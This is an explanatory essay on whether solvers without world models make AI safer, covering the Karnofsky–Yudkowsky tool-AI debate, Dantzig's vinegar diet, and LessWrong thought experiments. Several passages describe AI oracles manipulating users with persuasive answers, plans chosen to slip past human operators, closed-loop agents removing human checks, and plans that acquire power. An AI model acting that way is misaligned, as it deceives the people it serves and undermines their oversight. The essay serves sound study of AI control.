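# World knowledge supplied to problem solvers through specifications and human operators

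## What a solver without a world model is, and who supplies the missing knowledge

A solver is a computer program that searches for answers to formal problems. Route planners, timetabling software and theorem provers all contain one. Most solvers have no world model, which is a representation of the real world that can be used to predict what would happen in it. Such a solver works only with the symbols and numbers in the problem it receives, so people have to turn part of the world into a formal problem and then translate the formal answer into action.

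Several AI safety proposals would keep this division of labour even for extremely powerful AI. Their rationale is that a machine with no information about people, computers or politics can hardly plan against anyone. The worry is that the danger then lies with the people who write the problems and carry out the answers. The question of whether this lowers the risk or only moves it arose in practice with linear programming, a 1940s method for choosing quantities under constraints, and again in 2025 and 2026 with theorem-proving oracles and AI-guided search.

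### A route from depot to clinic

A formal problem has a set X of candidate answers. It may also have constraints that rule some of them out, and it usually has an objective, a function f that gives every candidate a number. The task is to find an x in X that satisfies the constraints and makes f(x) as large (or as small) as possible. The formal statement of the problem is called the specification.

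Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a clinic. The author of the problem writes 1 for the depot, 4 for the clinic, and 2 and 3 for two junctions in between, then lists five roads with their driving times in minutes: 4 between points 1 and 2, 7 between 1 and 3, 2 between 2 and 3, 6 between 2 and 4, and 5 between 3 and 4. The candidates are all chains of roads that visit no point twice, the constraints fix the start at 1 and the end at 4, and the objective is the smallest total. There are four possible routes:

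| Route | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 1–2–4 | 10 |
| 1–2–3–4 | 11 |
| 1–3–4 | 12 |
| 1–3–2–4 | 15 |

The solver returns 1–2–4. The calculation doesn't depend on vans or clinics. If the same five numbers were the prices of links in a telephone network, the output would be identical.

Now suppose the road between 2 and 4 crosses a bridge too weak for the van. The answer is still correct for the problem as written. If the author removes that road from the list, the solver instead returns 1–2–3–4, which takes one minute longer. Leaving out the weak bridge is an example of a specification gap, a difference between what a specification contains and the facts or aims its author meant to capture. Extra computing power does not close the gap, because the input does not contain the missing fact.

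Checking the answer does not supply the missing knowledge either. A checker is a simple program that confirms whether an answer meets the specification. Here it would check that the roads are on the list and join up, and add the minutes. To confirm that no shorter route exists, it needs help, which a solver can provide as a certificate, a piece of data that lets the checker work quickly. In this case the certificate can be the numbers 0, 4, 6 and 10, attached to points 1 to 4 in order. No road on the list takes fewer minutes than the difference between the numbers at its two ends, so no route from 1 to 4 can take less than 10 minutes. The proof is valid, so the checker accepts the route even though it crosses the weak bridge.

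When nobody can write the objective as a formula, a program, simulation or physical test, called an evaluator, scores candidates during the search instead. For example, a traffic simulator can run each route at rush hour. The operator is the person who interprets the answer and decides whether and how to carry it out, here the dispatcher or the driver.

A specification can also allow several valid answers. If the author had asked for any route of at most 12 minutes, three of the four routes would have qualified, and the solver would have had a free choice among them. In a textbook algorithm, incidental details of the code determine that choice, and it is usually harmless. The choice matters more when nobody understands how the solver arrives at its answers.

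### The General Problem Solver

Programs of this kind are almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they had built to imitate students solving logic exercises aloud. They called it general because they had separated its search methods from the subject matter, which people wrote in for each new field.

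For symbolic logic, people supplied GPS with the objects (logical expressions), twelve rules for turning one expression into another, a list of the ways two expressions can differ, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table linking each difference to the rules that affect it. The paper calls the rules "operators", a use of the word unrelated to the human operator above. GPS compared its current expression with the target, selected the most important difference, looked up a rule in the table and tried to apply it. If the rule did not fit, the program worked on the smaller task of making it fit.

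In one of the paper's examples, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". R is on the wrong side, so GPS uses the table to find a rule that swaps sides. It then finds an "if … then" where there should be an "or". One rule from the table doesn't help, but the next turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q finishes the derivation. With a different set of objects and rules, the same methods proved the identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 in 33 goals and subgoals.

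Newell and colleagues write that a program could work out the table of connections for itself by comparing the two sides of each rule. That would save labour but add no outside knowledge, since the program would be deriving the connections from rules that people had written.

Logic suits this treatment because twelve rules can cover the whole exercise. The paper's everyday example is harder. A parent wants to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, a car changes distance, the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and a telephone reaches the shop. Someone would have to enter each of these facts about the world, and nobody could say when the list was complete.

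A planning method in GPS is an early, contained example of what an incomplete list does. The method strips detail from a problem (in logic, it ignores the order of the symbols and the connectives between them), solves the simplified version, and uses that solution as a plan for the real one. In the paper's example, the first plan worked in the simplified problem but failed in the full one, and the second plan succeeded. GPS could discover the failure because the omitted detail was still in the computer. If an author leaves a weak bridge out of a specification, the solver cannot discover the omission this way, because the missing detail can be found only at the bridge itself.

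### Oracles, tools and the argument of 2012

An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. A tool AI computes or recommends and leaves action to its user. Both ideas have long attracted people who want the benefits of a powerful AI without letting it act on its own initiative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was already tired of them when he wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that good answers come from a powerful search whether or not the machine takes physical action, and he asked whether an oracle would weigh the consequences of its answers as its users would.

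Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued the opposite in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user reject it. He described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and the alternatives that also scored well. Nearly all software keeps calculation and execution separate, and he saw no reason why advanced AI should not do the same. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive.

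Karnofsky's deeper reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if people launched an all-powerful agent because of a proof that its goals were safe, even if a hundred excellent people had checked the proof. A tool would let people experiment first.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not yet a design. An advanced version of Google Maps would need four components that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to search through plans, and one to explain the result. Because the search cannot examine every plan, it relies on shortcuts, and its answer reflects both the stated goal and whatever the algorithm happens to find easily. Explaining the result is also difficult. If the machine proposes a DNA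 sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify the claim and have to trust it. If the designers reward answers for their effect on the reader, they risk getting answers like one that a commenter had invented. In that example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine says that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

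In the comments, Karnofsky proposed computing a plan, printing it with a fixed routine that has no goal of its own, inspecting it, adjusting the program until the plan looks safe, and only then carrying it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that the machine's internal representations might mean nothing to a human reader, in which case a fixed routine could not print anything intelligible. He conceded that routing plans through a person might gain something, but admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what.

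Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both had in mind a machine that models the world. Yudkowsky's objection about the deadly prognosis does not apply to a solver without a world model, because it depends on predicting how a patient will react, and a solver with no information about patients cannot do that. His objections about shortcuts and unverifiable answers still apply. Karnofsky's position is also weaker for such a solver, because it cannot report the likely effects of an action, so people have to predict them themselves.

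A reader came close to this version of the idea in a comment on *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012), which argues that the tool proposal moves nearly all the difficulty into the summary that people read. The reader's "Math Oracle" would receive axioms and a statement to prove or disprove, and would return to its initial state after each problem. The reader argued that no intelligence could work out from so little information which of countless possible worlds it was in. Another commenter replied that the system's usefulness depends on how much outside knowledge people give it. With only axioms, it can do pure mathematics. With physics as well, it can do engineering, and with enough knowledge of the Earth and its inhabitants, it may become dangerous. Neither commenter offered a proof, but the second identified a trade-off between usefulness and safety that any such design has to face.

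The leading AI systems of 2026 have broad knowledge of the world and act through tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, so a solver without a world model is now either a deliberate design choice or a component of a larger system. If a language model writes the specification and reads the answer, the larger system has a world model even though the solver has none, and people may no longer do either task.

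### Five places where things can go wrong

The route problem is small enough to show every kind of failure.

- The specification may contain missing or false facts. The weak bridge is one example, and a mistyped driving time would be another.
- The specification may contain a wrong or harmful aim. Perhaps the dispatcher cared about a smooth ride for a patient and wrote down minutes because minutes were easy to measure. Or the author wants something bad and states it perfectly: a commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post imagined someone asking a well-behaved oracle how to take over the world and receiving an answer that worked.
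- The checker or evaluator may be faulty. A traffic simulator that leaves out the school run will favour the road past the school. Formal proof does not remove the problem, since people can accept a bad one. Karnofsky quotes a comment by Wei Dai that security proofs in cryptography still turn out to be wrong, or to rest on a wrong definition of security, after decades of research.
- The operator may err or obey blindly. The driver sees the weight limit at the bridge and drives on because the screen says so, or takes a wrong turning after a perfectly good answer.
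- The solver may learn about the world from its inputs, or exploit its free choice among valid answers. A list of numbered points gives little away. A real road map with names, coordinates and traffic counts describes a particular city, and a capable enough solver could infer things from it that the author never meant to supply. It could then use its freedom among the three routes of at most 12 minutes to pick the one that serves some purpose nobody wrote down.

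Withholding world knowledge directly affects the last of these but does not improve the other four. It can make them worse, because people have to supply by hand the knowledge that a better-informed system would already have.

### Moving the risk and keeping its total

Almost by construction, these designs lead to fewer accidents that begin in the machine and more that begin with authors and operators. Critics often say that the designs "only move" the risk to people, which also implies that the total expected harm across all five places stays the same. That does not follow, because the danger from the solver may fall by more or less than the danger from people rises, so the total could decrease or increase.

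One reason to expect it to fall is that people who carry out a plan step by step can stop. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill every human one at a time, and human operators would grow suspicious after the first one or two murders. He concludes that a tool that models its users will propose only plans they will not want to stop until it is too late. But selecting such plans requires a model of the users. A solver without one cannot search for plans that will get past its operators, though it may still hit on a harmful, irreversible plan by accident.

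The reason to expect a rise is that the ignorance that keeps a solver from scheming also keeps it from warning its operator. A system that knew the city and shared the dispatcher's aims would have mentioned the bridge. Human attention is also slow and expensive, and Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already runs without it: drivers do not approve each change in a car's fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could read them. An operator who must approve hundreds of answers a day will eventually approve them unread, which removes the feedback that Karnofsky's case depended on.

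## The diet problem and the linear program that recommended vinegar

One of the first problems people gave to a solver of this kind was choosing a cheap diet. American nutritionists had published plenty of "low-cost" diets by the early 1940s, but nobody seemed to have worked out the lowest cost of a diet that met the nutritionists' standards. The economist George Stigler set out to do so in *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945). He took 77 foods at 1939 prices and looked for the cheapest mix that would give a moderately active man enough calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins.

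Stigler complained that there was no "direct method of finding the minimum", according to *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a Google programming tutorial that reproduces his data. He used trial and error to arrive at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, which cost $39.93 a year.

George Dantzig, a mathematician mechanising the US Air Force's planning, devised the direct method two years later. His simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted answers, improving the objective, until no neighbouring corner is better. In autumn 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data. Laderman had no computer, so he gave nine clerks with desk calculators eight or nine columns of figures each. Their calculations did not use anything they knew about food. As Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), they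 took about 120 man-days to find the optimal diet, which cost $39.69 and had beef liver in place of Stigler's evaporated milk.

The exact method saved 24 cents a year, or 0.6 per cent. The contents of the specification mattered far more. *Applications of Stigler's Diet Problem* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Home Economics put the cost of a bare minimum diet for the same year at $78 to $104.

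### Beans and squash

Stigler's problem is a linear program because costs and nutrients simply add up: two pounds of flour cost twice as much as one and contain twice the iron. Let x₁ to x₇₇ be the amounts of the foods, c₁ to c₇₇ their prices, aᵢⱼ the quantity of nutrient i in one unit of food j, and bᵢ the minimum for nutrient i. The task is to

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … ≥ bᵢ for each of the nine nutrients, with no amount below zero.

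*Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2023) gives a version of the diet problem small enough to solve by hand. It uses Boston supermarket prices and the needs of an active 30-year-old woman.

| Per serving | Price | Iron | Vitamin A | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black beans | $0.36 | 2.71 mg | none | 130 kcal |
| Butternut squash | $0.51 | 0.98 mg | 745 µg | 63 kcal |

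She needs at least 18 mg of iron and 700 µg of vitamin A a day. With x servings of beans and y of squash, the program is to

minimise 0.36x + 0.51y

subject to 2.71x + 0.98y ≥ 18 and 745y ≥ 700, with x and y at least zero.

Only squash contains vitamin A, so y must be at least 700/745, or 0.94. That much squash also provides 0.92 mg of iron, which leaves 17.08 mg still needed. A dollar buys 7.5 mg of iron as beans and only 1.9 mg as squash, so the rest should come from beans, which gives x = 17.08/2.71, or 6.30. The diet costs $2.75 a day.

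A certificate can prove that no cheaper mix exists, as the numbers on the junctions did for the van's route. If iron is valued at 13.28 cents per milligram and vitamin A at 0.051 cents per microgram, the nutrients in a serving of beans are worth 36 cents and those in a serving of squash 51 cents, which is what the foods cost. The required amounts are worth $2.75 in total, so no mix of the two foods can supply them for less.

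The proof is sound, but the specification had no energy requirement. This diet provides 878 kcal a day, and a woman who lived on it would slowly starve because she needs 2,330.

The missing constraint is 130x + 63y = 2,330. Beans are also the cheaper source of energy, so adding this constraint leaves squash at 0.94 servings and nearly triples beans to 17.47, about two and a half kilograms a day. The cost rises to $6.77.

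This diet contains 48 mg of iron, which exceeds the recommended maximum of 45 mg. (Wallingford and Masters include that maximum from the start, but it didn't affect the first answer.) Replacing some of the beans with squash would lower the iron slightly, but the 3,000 µg maximum for vitamin A limits squash to 4.03 servings, and the diet would then still contain 47 mg of iron. No mix of the two foods meets all the constraints, so a solver can only report that they conflict.

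The linear program could not recommend tortillas because corn flour was not on its original list of foods. Wallingford and Masters add it, at 33 cents, 440 kcal and 2.90 mg of iron per serving. The optimal diet becomes 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash. It costs $2.48, less than the earlier diet, on which a person would have starved.

When constraints conflict, the program returns no answer, so the author at least knows that something needs attention, which was not apparent from the $2.75 diet. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026) recounts a study of infant feeding in which the available foods could supply only 63 per cent of the recommended iron. The program returned no diet, although the best available one would have been more useful.

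### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear program choose his meals. He limited calories to under 1,500 a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. He had no interest in saving money, so he replaced the objective of minimising cost with one of maximising the feeling of fullness, because he thought the trouble with diets was that one is always hungry. After much thought he measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

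Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy. Fulkerson believed people solved such models to get schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Dantzig still told his wife, Anne, to serve whatever RAND's IBM 701 computer prescribed, starting with supper that night.

| Absurd item in the menu | Gap in the specification | Dantzig's repair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero | Struck vinegar off the list of foods |
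| 200 bouillon cubes a day | No limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| Two pounds of bran a day | No limit on bran | A maximum for bran |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | No limit on molasses | None: Anne ended the experiment |

Vinegar is almost entirely water, but the data source listed it as a weak acid containing no water, so its full weight counted towards fullness. The quantity recommended is a little suspicious, because real vinegar has perhaps 200 kcal a litre and a working calorie limit should have kept the solver under ten litres. Either the data also understated the calories, or nearly forty years of retelling inflated the figure.

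Dantzig stirred four bouillon cubes into a cup of hot water, took a mouthful and spat out what he called pure brine. He then telephoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. According to Dantzig, his limit of three cubes was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

Dantzig's three repairs were narrow. Each removed or limited the food that had benefited most from a gap in the model, but left the gap for the next food to benefit from. Removing vinegar left the water figures for the other foods unchecked. Limiting bouillon cubes did not limit salt, so another salty food could have replaced them. When he limited bran, molasses replaced it in an otherwise almost identical menu, apparently because the two had similar nutrients.

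One wrong zero among 500 foods was enough to ruin the first menu, because maximising selects the foods that score highest, and a food whose score is wildly overstated is a strong candidate. The missing upper limits are a subtler fault. Stigler's specification had none either, but that hardly mattered because he was minimising cost and every extra pound of food raised the bill. AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a textbook chapter, notes that cost-minimising models usually have lower limits rather than upper ones. Dantzig kept that kind of specification but maximised instead of minimising. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, likewise observes that maximising the objective in his own diet program gives no finite answer until someone adds a limit on capacity. A list of constraints that works well under one objective can therefore be useless under another, so past success with the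 list is weak evidence that it is complete.

### Why the errors did no harm

Dantzig's program produced one menu a day, each a short list of groceries, so Anne could see what was wrong with a menu without knowing any mathematics. She warned him that on two pounds of bran he might not even make it to the hospital. The program only recommended food, and someone still had to prepare it, so Dantzig could try a mouthful of bouillon before committing himself to 200 cubes. This arrangement worked, and it is roughly what Karnofsky had in mind for tool AI.

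It helped that Dantzig wrote the specification, ran the program and had to eat the diet it recommended. He had every reason to check the results closely, and he could add whatever he noticed at breakfast to the program that day.

The doctor's remark about salt explains why the requirements were incomplete. Nutritionists had written them for people, who could be trusted to supply the obvious parts themselves. Dantzig copied the requirements into a program that lacked this common sense, so it was applied only when people read the program's answers.

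Anne eventually told him that the computer's menus contained some good ideas and that she would put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds on it.

### Wrong answers that look reasonable

A diet program can produce a plausible menu that provides far too little energy. Smith, writing half in jest for overweight economists, excluded foods he considered unpalatable, then minimised calories subject to minimums for protein and seven vitamins and minerals. The optimum was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ. This looks like a strict but sensible slimming diet, but it provides only 349 kcal a day, about 15 per cent of what Wallingford and Masters's active woman needs. Someone trying to lose weight expects to be hungry, so even hunger would give them little warning that the diet was inadequate.

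Other faults cause no sensation. Masters, Wallingford and colleagues (2025), in *Are healthy foods affordable?*, point out that people cannot see, taste or smell many of the components of food that affect their future health. Stigler saw a related problem in his data. The vitamin C in 100 grams of apple ranged from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety, and storage and cooking also affected it. If the table lists the variety with the most vitamin C and the shop sells the one with the least, the eater gets about a tenth of the amount used in the program's calculation. The menu would look the same either way, so neither Anne nor a checker working from the same table could have caught the error.

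Fulkerson's remark is also relevant here because most computed plans are for other people. Huiberts reports that Sitansu Mittra of Penn State University began applying the diet problem to food in Pennsylvania's prisons in 1971, and by 1975 was describing the project as fully operational and highly successful. Huiberts mentions this alongside a 2020 report on American prison food in which 94 per cent of the prisoners who responded said they could not eat enough to feel full. The report attributes the decline in prison food partly to rigid central planning, but the connection is loose because Huiberts offers no evidence that linear programs chose these prisoners' meals. Still, prison meal planning lacks the safeguard Dantzig had in planning his own diet. A planner who does not eat the food can call a diet successful because it meets the specification, and the people who notice its faults have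 no say in the next version. Workers who can change a computed plan on the spot are better placed to correct such faults.

Repeated repair does improve a specification, given enough time. Locks (1980) used standard serving sizes, a ceiling of 90 servings a month and lower and upper limits on 11 nutrients, then computed a second diet with extra constraints for palatability. The full exercise by Wallingford and Masters has 21 minimums and 16 maximums on 22 nutrients, plus the energy requirement, and its diet for the woman consists of familiar foods that students can imagine eating, at $2.88 a day. Reaching that specification took almost eighty years of nutrition research and complaints about menus, even though everybody has daily experience with food. Wallingford and Masters say the diet still falls short of official guidelines, which recommend more than just adequate nutrients.

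Dantzig's way of finding faults also depends on having few answers to read. An automated search that scores thousands of candidates can exploit a faulty test before anyone looks at a result, and the winning candidate may well be a plausible error like the haddock rather than an obvious one like the vinegar.

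## A thought experiment about a program that maximises any given function

Linear programs handle only problems in which costs and quantities combine by addition. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI, a sceptic of the usual stories about dangerous AI asked what could go wrong if a solver with equally little knowledge of the world could maximise any function.

The exchange took place under the sceptic's post, *Using computers to find a cure*. In the stories, a machine told to cure cancer kills everyone to eliminate the disease. The sceptic pointed out that typing "cure cancer" into a solver would only produce an error message, because a solver has no goal of its own and nothing to define one on.

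People would have to start with a crude biochemical model of healthy and cancerous cells. The candidates would be chemicals to add to the model, and the objective could be

f = (fraction of cancer cells strongly disrupted) × (fraction of healthy cells not strongly disrupted).

The formula already rules out a poison that kills the patient by disrupting every cell, which scores 1 × 0 = 0, and plain water, which scores 0 × 1 = 0. It doesn't rule out every bad drug. Suppose one chemical disrupts 95 per cent of the cancer cells and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, while another disrupts 80 per cent of the cancer cells and no healthy ones. The first scores 0.855 and the second 0.80. The solver returns the first, even if the healthy cells it disrupts are in the heart, because the formula gives all healthy cells equal weight. Chemists would still have to make and test the drug, so they would have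 several chances to notice the harm.

One commenter objected that the hard part is choosing the candidates, because too narrow a set leaves out the cure and too wide a set keeps the search from ever finding it. The sceptic replied that chemists understand the chemistry and lack only computing power. The commenter thought they also lacked knowledge. If so, a better solver would not help, just as more calculation could not have added corn flour to a diet program's list of foods.

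### Wei Dai's two steps

Wei Dai, the cryptographer whom Karnofsky quoted on security proofs, asked whether AI would ever go beyond solving biochemical puzzles to making the cure and delivering it to everyone who needs it.

The sceptic responded with a thought experiment about a program that accepts any data type (the form that every candidate must have, such as three numbers or a list of chemicals) and any function over it, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The program is almost magically powerful, and the sceptic excluded only absurd requests, such as an exact simulation of history since the Big Bang that includes the computer running the program. The challenge was to describe how people would use the program and what mistakes they would make. Anyone who mentioned a function had to say what its inputs were.

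Requiring a function to have stated inputs rules out many frightening examples. "Maximise paperclips" is not yet a function because it doesn't state any. If the inputs are ways of bending simulated wire in a simulated workshop, the program will return an efficient way to bend wire, because it can only choose among those inputs.

Dai accepted the rule and proposed two steps. In the first, the candidates are neural networks. The function runs each network and scores how closely its behaviour matches records of a real person, perhaps chat logs. Dai hoped the highest-scoring network would be an accurate model of that person's mind.

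In the second step, he would use the model to help design a safe AI. He linked to an earlier idea of his, probably one from another LessWrong thread, *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* In that idea, the solver searches for short phrases that a simulated person, acting as the evaluator, would regard as insights.

The sceptic replied that the first step would fail. Suppose the records contain 10,000 questions and a woman's answers. If someone asked her the same questions again, she might repeat her exact words only a fifth of the time, because of her mood and random noise in her nerve cells. A perfect model of her would therefore score about 20 per cent. A network that stored the 10,000 answers would score 100 per cent and win. It could output anything when asked how to build a safe AI, because that question is not in the records and the function rewards only agreement with them.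 The sceptic concluded that Dai would get useless answers and the world would survive.

This is a fair criticism of the function as Dai stated it, but useless answers are easy to notice, and Dai would then repair the function, much as Dantzig did after the vinegar. One repair is to make the network too small to store the answers. A commenter in the 3-SAT thread explained why this might work. The smallest circuit that outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and the next hundred Fibonacci numbers contains the rule that each number is the sum of the previous two, rather than a list of the numbers. A small network that came close to the woman's answers would likewise have to capture some regularities in how she thinks. Its errors would be harder to spot, so the first version's harmless failure is little reassurance about the repaired one.

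Dai agreed that not every mistake would be fatal. He had placed the danger in the second step, where careless users might end up "hacking" their own minds. A search for phrases that people regard as insights will also find phrases that merely persuade them. The person who proposed the insight search in the 3-SAT thread had suggested precautions:

- keep the phrases short
- print the best 100,000 in random order instead of only the winner
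- have a team review them
- mix the best 10,000 from each of ten simulated people

With these, the proposer argued, the method would be no worse than ordinary thinking, since people can also talk themselves into nonsense unaided.

Random order weakens the selection only slightly. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 64 billion billion six-word phrases, so the best 100,000 are still one in 640 trillion. Ordinary thinking never selects that strongly for whatever sounds convincing.

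The sceptic also replied that the deluded user would still have to build a working machine to do great harm, and technical nonsense does not work. This reply is good where tests reveal mistakes, but weak if the false insight concerns what the machine should aim at, because the machine can then work perfectly and pursue the wrong thing. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of Dai's brief posts, describes fields in which people deceive themselves because they produce ideas faster than they can check them. The philosophy behind a safe AI's goals is plausibly one of those fields, while the engineering of such an AI mostly is not.

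### World models that people can inspect

The sceptic also argued that people would have to build a world model before they could write a goal such as "everyone who has cancer gets the cure", because the goal must be defined in terms of the model. Building the model only involves fitting data, so it doesn't require a machine with goals in the world. Once people have the model, they can run the solver on it, look at the results and correct the goal. These trial runs are easy, whereas connecting the solver to real machinery takes deliberate effort. The sceptic compared people who fear that a solver will go straight from goal to action without testing to someone who warns a surgeon against taking out tonsils from the wrong end of the patient, a mistake that surgeons don't need special care to avoid.

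Much depends on whether people can understand the model. The sceptic thought people could inspect any competent model of physics by placing a virtual camera inside it. If a solver had helped build the model, people could insist that it have a spatial layout they can draw.

*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* describes how that could fail. Suppose people want a world model in which they can find the diamonds. They write the laws of motion themselves, as a quantum chemistry simulation, and let a solver search only for a starting arrangement of atoms and for rules that translate the simulated atoms into predicted observations. They expect to recognise a diamond in the simulation because they wrote it. But the solver may return an arrangement in which the atoms form a computer that works out the observations more efficiently, together with rules for reading its output. The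 predictions would then be excellent, but a view of the simulated atoms would show a computer and no diamonds.

This is also a thought experiment, and simulating a planet atom by atom is far beyond any real machine. It applies to the sceptic's suggestion of using the solver to build the model, though not to a model of cells that biochemists write by hand, because the function rewards accurate prediction but not using the atoms as their authors intended. Restricting the candidates can help. For example, convolutional networks, which programmers use to recognise images, apply the same test at every position in a picture, so every candidate in a search among them has this structure. Nobody has a comparable way to restrict a search to models of the world that a person can read.

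Dai also objected by asking whether the sceptic was assuming that nobody would be tempted to build an AI that made models and optimised over them in a closed loop, with no person in between. The sceptic replied that such machines would come late and add no new ability, because everyone would already be using the same modelling and optimising algorithms as tools. The sceptic compared their arrival to the birth of a perfectly selfish child with an IQ of exactly 100 in a society of trained experts, which nobody would care about.

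The sceptic also doubted that anyone knew how to represent a machine inside its own world model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, offers some support. A real agent is part of its environment, so it cannot treat that environment as a function to maximise from outside. The imaginary solver is always given a function, so extra power alone would not turn it into an agent.

Still, people automate work because it is faster and cheaper, whether or not the automated version can do anything new. Dai was right about the temptation, since today's AI agents were commercially attractive long before anyone had solved the theoretical problems of self-representation. The selfish child may still be harmless among experts with the same tools, but that depends on whether they use them as quickly as the child does, and those who inspect every model will be slower. Dai had also pointed out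 that a dangerous lathe hurts only its operator, while the owner of a powerful optimiser might take over the world through economic competition alone. The sceptic answered that one can invent a story of doom or rescue for any technology, which is true but doesn't address the danger to bystanders.

### What people would do with a fast 3-SAT solver

Computer scientists have a precise problem that comes close to the sceptic's imaginary program. In 3-SAT, the input is a formula such as

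(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and …

Each bracket contains three variables or their negations, and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every bracket is true. A solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most experts believe that no method can solve every formula in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

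Any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly can be translated into 3-SAT, so a fast 3-SAT solver would be very useful. It could also maximise any function that is quick to calculate. If scores run from one to a million, the user asks whether any candidate scores more than 500,000, then keeps halving the remaining range, and finds the maximum within twenty questions.

The participants in the 3-SAT thread invented uses for such a solver. One wanted to film a visit to every town hall in America by the shortest possible route. The more serious proposals differ in how much of the world the user has to put into the problem:

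| Use | Candidates | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a mathematical conjecture | Proofs up to a chosen length | Axioms and rules of proof |
| Break encryption | Keys | The cipher and some intercepted text |
| Predict the stock market | Small circuits | Past prices |
| Achieve an outcome in the world | Sequences of actions | A world model and a description of the outcome |

The solver has limits even in mathematics, because some short statements have only astronomically long proofs and others can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. One participant didn't mind these limits, because they had no interest in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, if it was longer than 10,000 pages.

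Breaking encryption could do great harm even if the specification had no gaps. Participants disagreed about whether the discoverer should keep quiet or publish, and one suggested giving banks a year or two of warning before releasing the method. The stock market proposal has a different weakness. Once several traders had the solver, their trades would probably make the old patterns disappear, and the data in the specification would be out of date.

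In the proposal in the last row of the table, the user first asks the solver for a model, no larger than a given size, that reproduces a body of sensory data within a given error. The user then asks which sequence of actions would, according to that model, produce a chosen outcome with a given probability. The participant who proposed this called the first question learning and the second planning, and concluded that a fast solver would make a dangerous AI comparatively easy to build, while a safe one would remain difficult. Another participant objected that the solver could answer only precisely defined questions, so someone would have to specify the outcome. The reply was that any property of the outcome would do.

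A solver used this way still has no world model of its own, but its first answer is a world model, because the sensory data supplied the necessary facts. A short program that inserts this answer into the second question and carries out the result would complete the closed loop that Dai worried about, without any change to the solver.

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a gentler arrangement, in which a genie answers in at most 1,000 characters and only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check. For example, it might reveal where the wreck of the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, and searchers could then go and look.

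Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, commenting on Aaronson's post, warned that this works less well for plans. If someone asks for a climate plan that people will expect to work, the plan is checked only against human opinion, and people can be convinced by plans that would fail. He suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is terrible. Even so, he thought an adversarial genie would be much more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

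The sceptic proposed putting human judgement into the objective in a similar way. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "outcome pump", a time machine that keeps resetting the world until it gets a favoured outcome. Its user wants to save his mother from a burning building and asks for a large distance between her and the building's centre. An explosion that threw her body into the street would satisfy that request. The sceptic would instead ask for a future in which the user presses a button marked "satisfied", and would have the user press it only after the rescue or after a die had come up six many times in a row. The chance of ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million, so any accident rarer than that would be less likely than the dice result. The pump could still make the user press the button by mistake, for instance through a twitch or a stroke, so the sceptic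 added a password and medical monitors. Each addition prevents one kind of false approval, and the user has to think of each kind in advance.

### If most successful plans are dangerous

All of this assumes that a harmless solver gives mostly harmless answers. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth, challenges that assumption. Wentworth argues that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by its chance of success, most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult task. Most of those plans would also hurt people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. The argument doesn't depend on who ranks the plans, so it applies to an oracle with no desires as much as to a scheming agent.

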